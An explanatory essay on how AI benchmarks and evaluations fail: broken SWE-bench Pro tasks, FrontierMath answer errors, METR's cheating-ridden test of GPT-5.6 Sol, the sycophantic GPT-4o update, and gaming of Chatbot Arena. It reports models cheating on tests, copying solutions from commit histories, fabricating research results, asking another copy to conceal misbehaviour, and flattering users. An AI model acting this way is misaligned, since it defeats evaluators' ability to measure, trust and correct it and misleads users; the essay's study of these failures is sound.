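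OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

An automated filter compared the descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code then examined these tasks, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of all 731 tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of all tasks. Neither count includes broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag, so the true share may be higher.

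As in the earlier audit, some tests were too strict and some descriptions omitted requirements. Other descriptions pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. The reviewers also found tests that covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did in 4.1%. Agents may notice more easily when a good program fails than when a poor one passes, because a failure leaves an error message to investigate.

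The best model scored 80.3%. Only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests probably accepted some incomplete fixes, and the model may have guessed or memorized the hidden requirements of other tasks.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. The fault lay in the models' search for a loophole, although it could succeed only because they had access to the histories.

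OpenAI's models compete on both benchmarks, so the company benefits if people blame the tests for its models' failures. But its findings also cast doubt on the high scores that it and its competitors had advertised.

### Wrong answers in a mathematics benchmark

FrontierMath consists of original problems by professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number, so marking looks exact. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before its release. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had a random sample reviewed again and found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

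In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flagged errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version of June 12 addressed errors in 147 of the 350 problems (42%). Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. In the hardest tier, it changed or removed 19 of the 50 problems.

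The errors were in the problems and their reference answers, not in the program that marks the submissions. If all 147 errors had made the answer key wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58%, and anyone scoring higher would have had to match some of the key's wrong answers.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's summary of the update, reports that scores rose on the corrected set while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. The errors therefore affected claims about the models' mathematical ability more than comparisons between models. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's own scores but doesn't explain the errors.

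### How the errors survived expert review

Experts had reviewed both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, yet later reviews found many more errors than expected. The later FrontierMath review may have found more partly because it counted smaller faults. But mistakes are also easy to miss when reading someone else's solution, because readers tend to follow the author's reasoning. Solving each problem independently would reveal more mistakes, but that can take days per problem.

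Coding tasks are similarly difficult to review. The fix and its tests come from the same pull request, so the tests match the fix. To notice that the tests are too strict, a reviewer has to imagine a different fix that would also work. OpenAI points out that programmers write these tests to confirm one specific change, not to define what every acceptable solution must do. People working on the project can also settle an unclear issue by discussing it, whereas the model gets only the written description.

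Strong models make such errors easier to find because they supply alternative solutions that a reviewer would otherwise have to imagine. Faulty tasks also account for a larger share of a strong model's failures. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks reject every correct answer. A weak model that solves 10% of the sound tasks fails 92 tasks in total, and 22% of those failures come from faulty tasks. A strong model that solves 90% of the sound tasks fails 28, and 71% of those failures come from faulty tasks. A reviewer who checks a few of the weak model's failures will mostly find real mistakes, so the faulty tasks can go unnoticed for years.

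Training tasks made from pull requests will probably have the same faults. As in the experiments with leaky tests, the effect on the policy would depend on whether the same shortcut is rewarded on many tasks.

### When cheating changes the measurement

A benchmark can also fail because the model cheats. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and couldn't produce a reliable measurement. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

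METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated those attempts.

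| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

How cheating is counted can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the four attempts are left out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why that interval is so wide.

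None of the three rules measures what the model could do without cheating. Counting the attempts where it cheated as failures can underestimate its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Any cheating that METR missed still counts as success, which raises the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. To judge whether the model was dangerous, METR relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks.

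In this case, the cheating came from both the model's search for loopholes and a test environment that contained some. METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. The evaluation also doesn't show what caused the model to cheat. Training on exploitable checks is a plausible explanation, since a small model learned to list trains in the experiment by Helff and colleagues, but METR tested only the finished model, not its training.

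The model also cheated outside METR's tasks. R&D World quotes OpenAI's safety report on the model, in which OpenAI acknowledges cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including one in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that such behaviour was so visible. It credits OpenAI with monitoring internal use and with not training the model on what it writes in its reasoning, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions. If a later model appears to cheat much less, it may have become more honest or learned to avoid detection, and METR says that an ordinary evaluation before release can't distinguish between the two. A model can also learn to fool a monitor whose findings guide its training.

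METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's system prompt on the night of April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

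OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks this happened. It trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

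Changing the weights on two rewards can reverse which of two answers scores higher overall, even if the scores from each reward stay the same. Suppose someone asks whether to quit their job tomorrow to sell homemade candles. In this invented example, the primary reward is 1 point higher for a frank answer than for a flattering one, while the user-feedback reward is 2 points higher for the flattering answer. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so training would make flattery more common.

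OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before the release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. OpenAI gave the positive measurements more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

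The A/B test was particularly unlikely to reveal this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and preferences between pairs of answers, which is much the same standard as the new reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, the model learns to flatter and then gets better test results for its flattery. The training experiments that used one language model as both the training judge and the final scorer have the same weakness.

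The fault here lay in the preferences the model learned from and the weight OpenAI gave them. There is no sign that the model exploited a bug, and the ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked in the moment.

It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI does not report a training run that left out only the ratings, which would isolate their effect.

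After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception and poor reliability as reasons to block a release. It also promised to act on testers' impressions even when an A/B test looks good. A test for sycophancy should catch a repeat of this failure, but there may be no test yet for the next unwanted behavior that users like.

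### Disputes over preference leaderboards

Public rankings based on people's preferences can distort models in a similar way, because companies compete for a high position. In the best-known ranking, Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in one month. Several of the researchers, including both lead authors, worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

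Private testing works like best-of-n selection, except that the company chooses among models instead of answers, so part of the winner's lead is luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objects that this gap is ordinary statistical noise, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. That is true, but the noise also makes repeated attempts worthwhile. With such a margin, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

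Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how large the benefit is in practice. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues estimated that testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, according to the summary of their results, but the main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions. The first estimate requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second requires about 27. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the researchers chose the variation in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena calculates that the benefit is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

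New votes remove the luck from a score but not the real differences between versions. Two different versions of a larger model that Singh and colleagues submitted scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. LMArena says helping developers find their best model is good. Replying to an earlier statement from the site, Willison said that letting companies pick their highest scorer from dozens of attempts and hide the rest encourages them to game the ranking. LMArena has since promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it will label the score as provisional until there are 2,000 new votes. It also says every developer may test several versions and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024.

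A version that people prefer isn't necessarily more capable. Meta's high-scoring entry on LMArena was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, not the model it released to the public. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters, and LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving it. The Decoder describes the version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The fault lay with both voters' preferences and Meta's decision to optimise for them, and nothing suggests that the model itself was looking for a loophole.

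Companies can also train on the questions that visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training set from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. The objection is fair, particularly because Liu and colleagues' policy scored well on a later version of ArenaHard by declining requests. But the experiment shows that familiarity with the questions can improve a model's score much more than it improves the model's general ability.

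Outsiders could try to influence the ranking as well. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) replayed about 1.7 million past votes and added false ones. An attacker can recognise a favoured model by its writing style or a hidden marker in its text, but the model appears in only about 1% of comparisons. Votes between other models also affect its rank, because all the scores depend on one another. When the false votes included those comparisons, a few hundred were enough to move the model up. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimated that an attacker would need roughly a thousand votes, assuming the site has no defences against bots. Both papers used offline simulations, and neither shows that anyone has rigged the real ranking.

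Even honest votes may not settle which model comes first. The Decoder reports that on most ranking platforms of this kind, removing fewer than 0.3% of the votes can change which model ranks first. This happens because the leading models' scores are very close, so a small advantage from luck, formatting or private testing can also decide their order.
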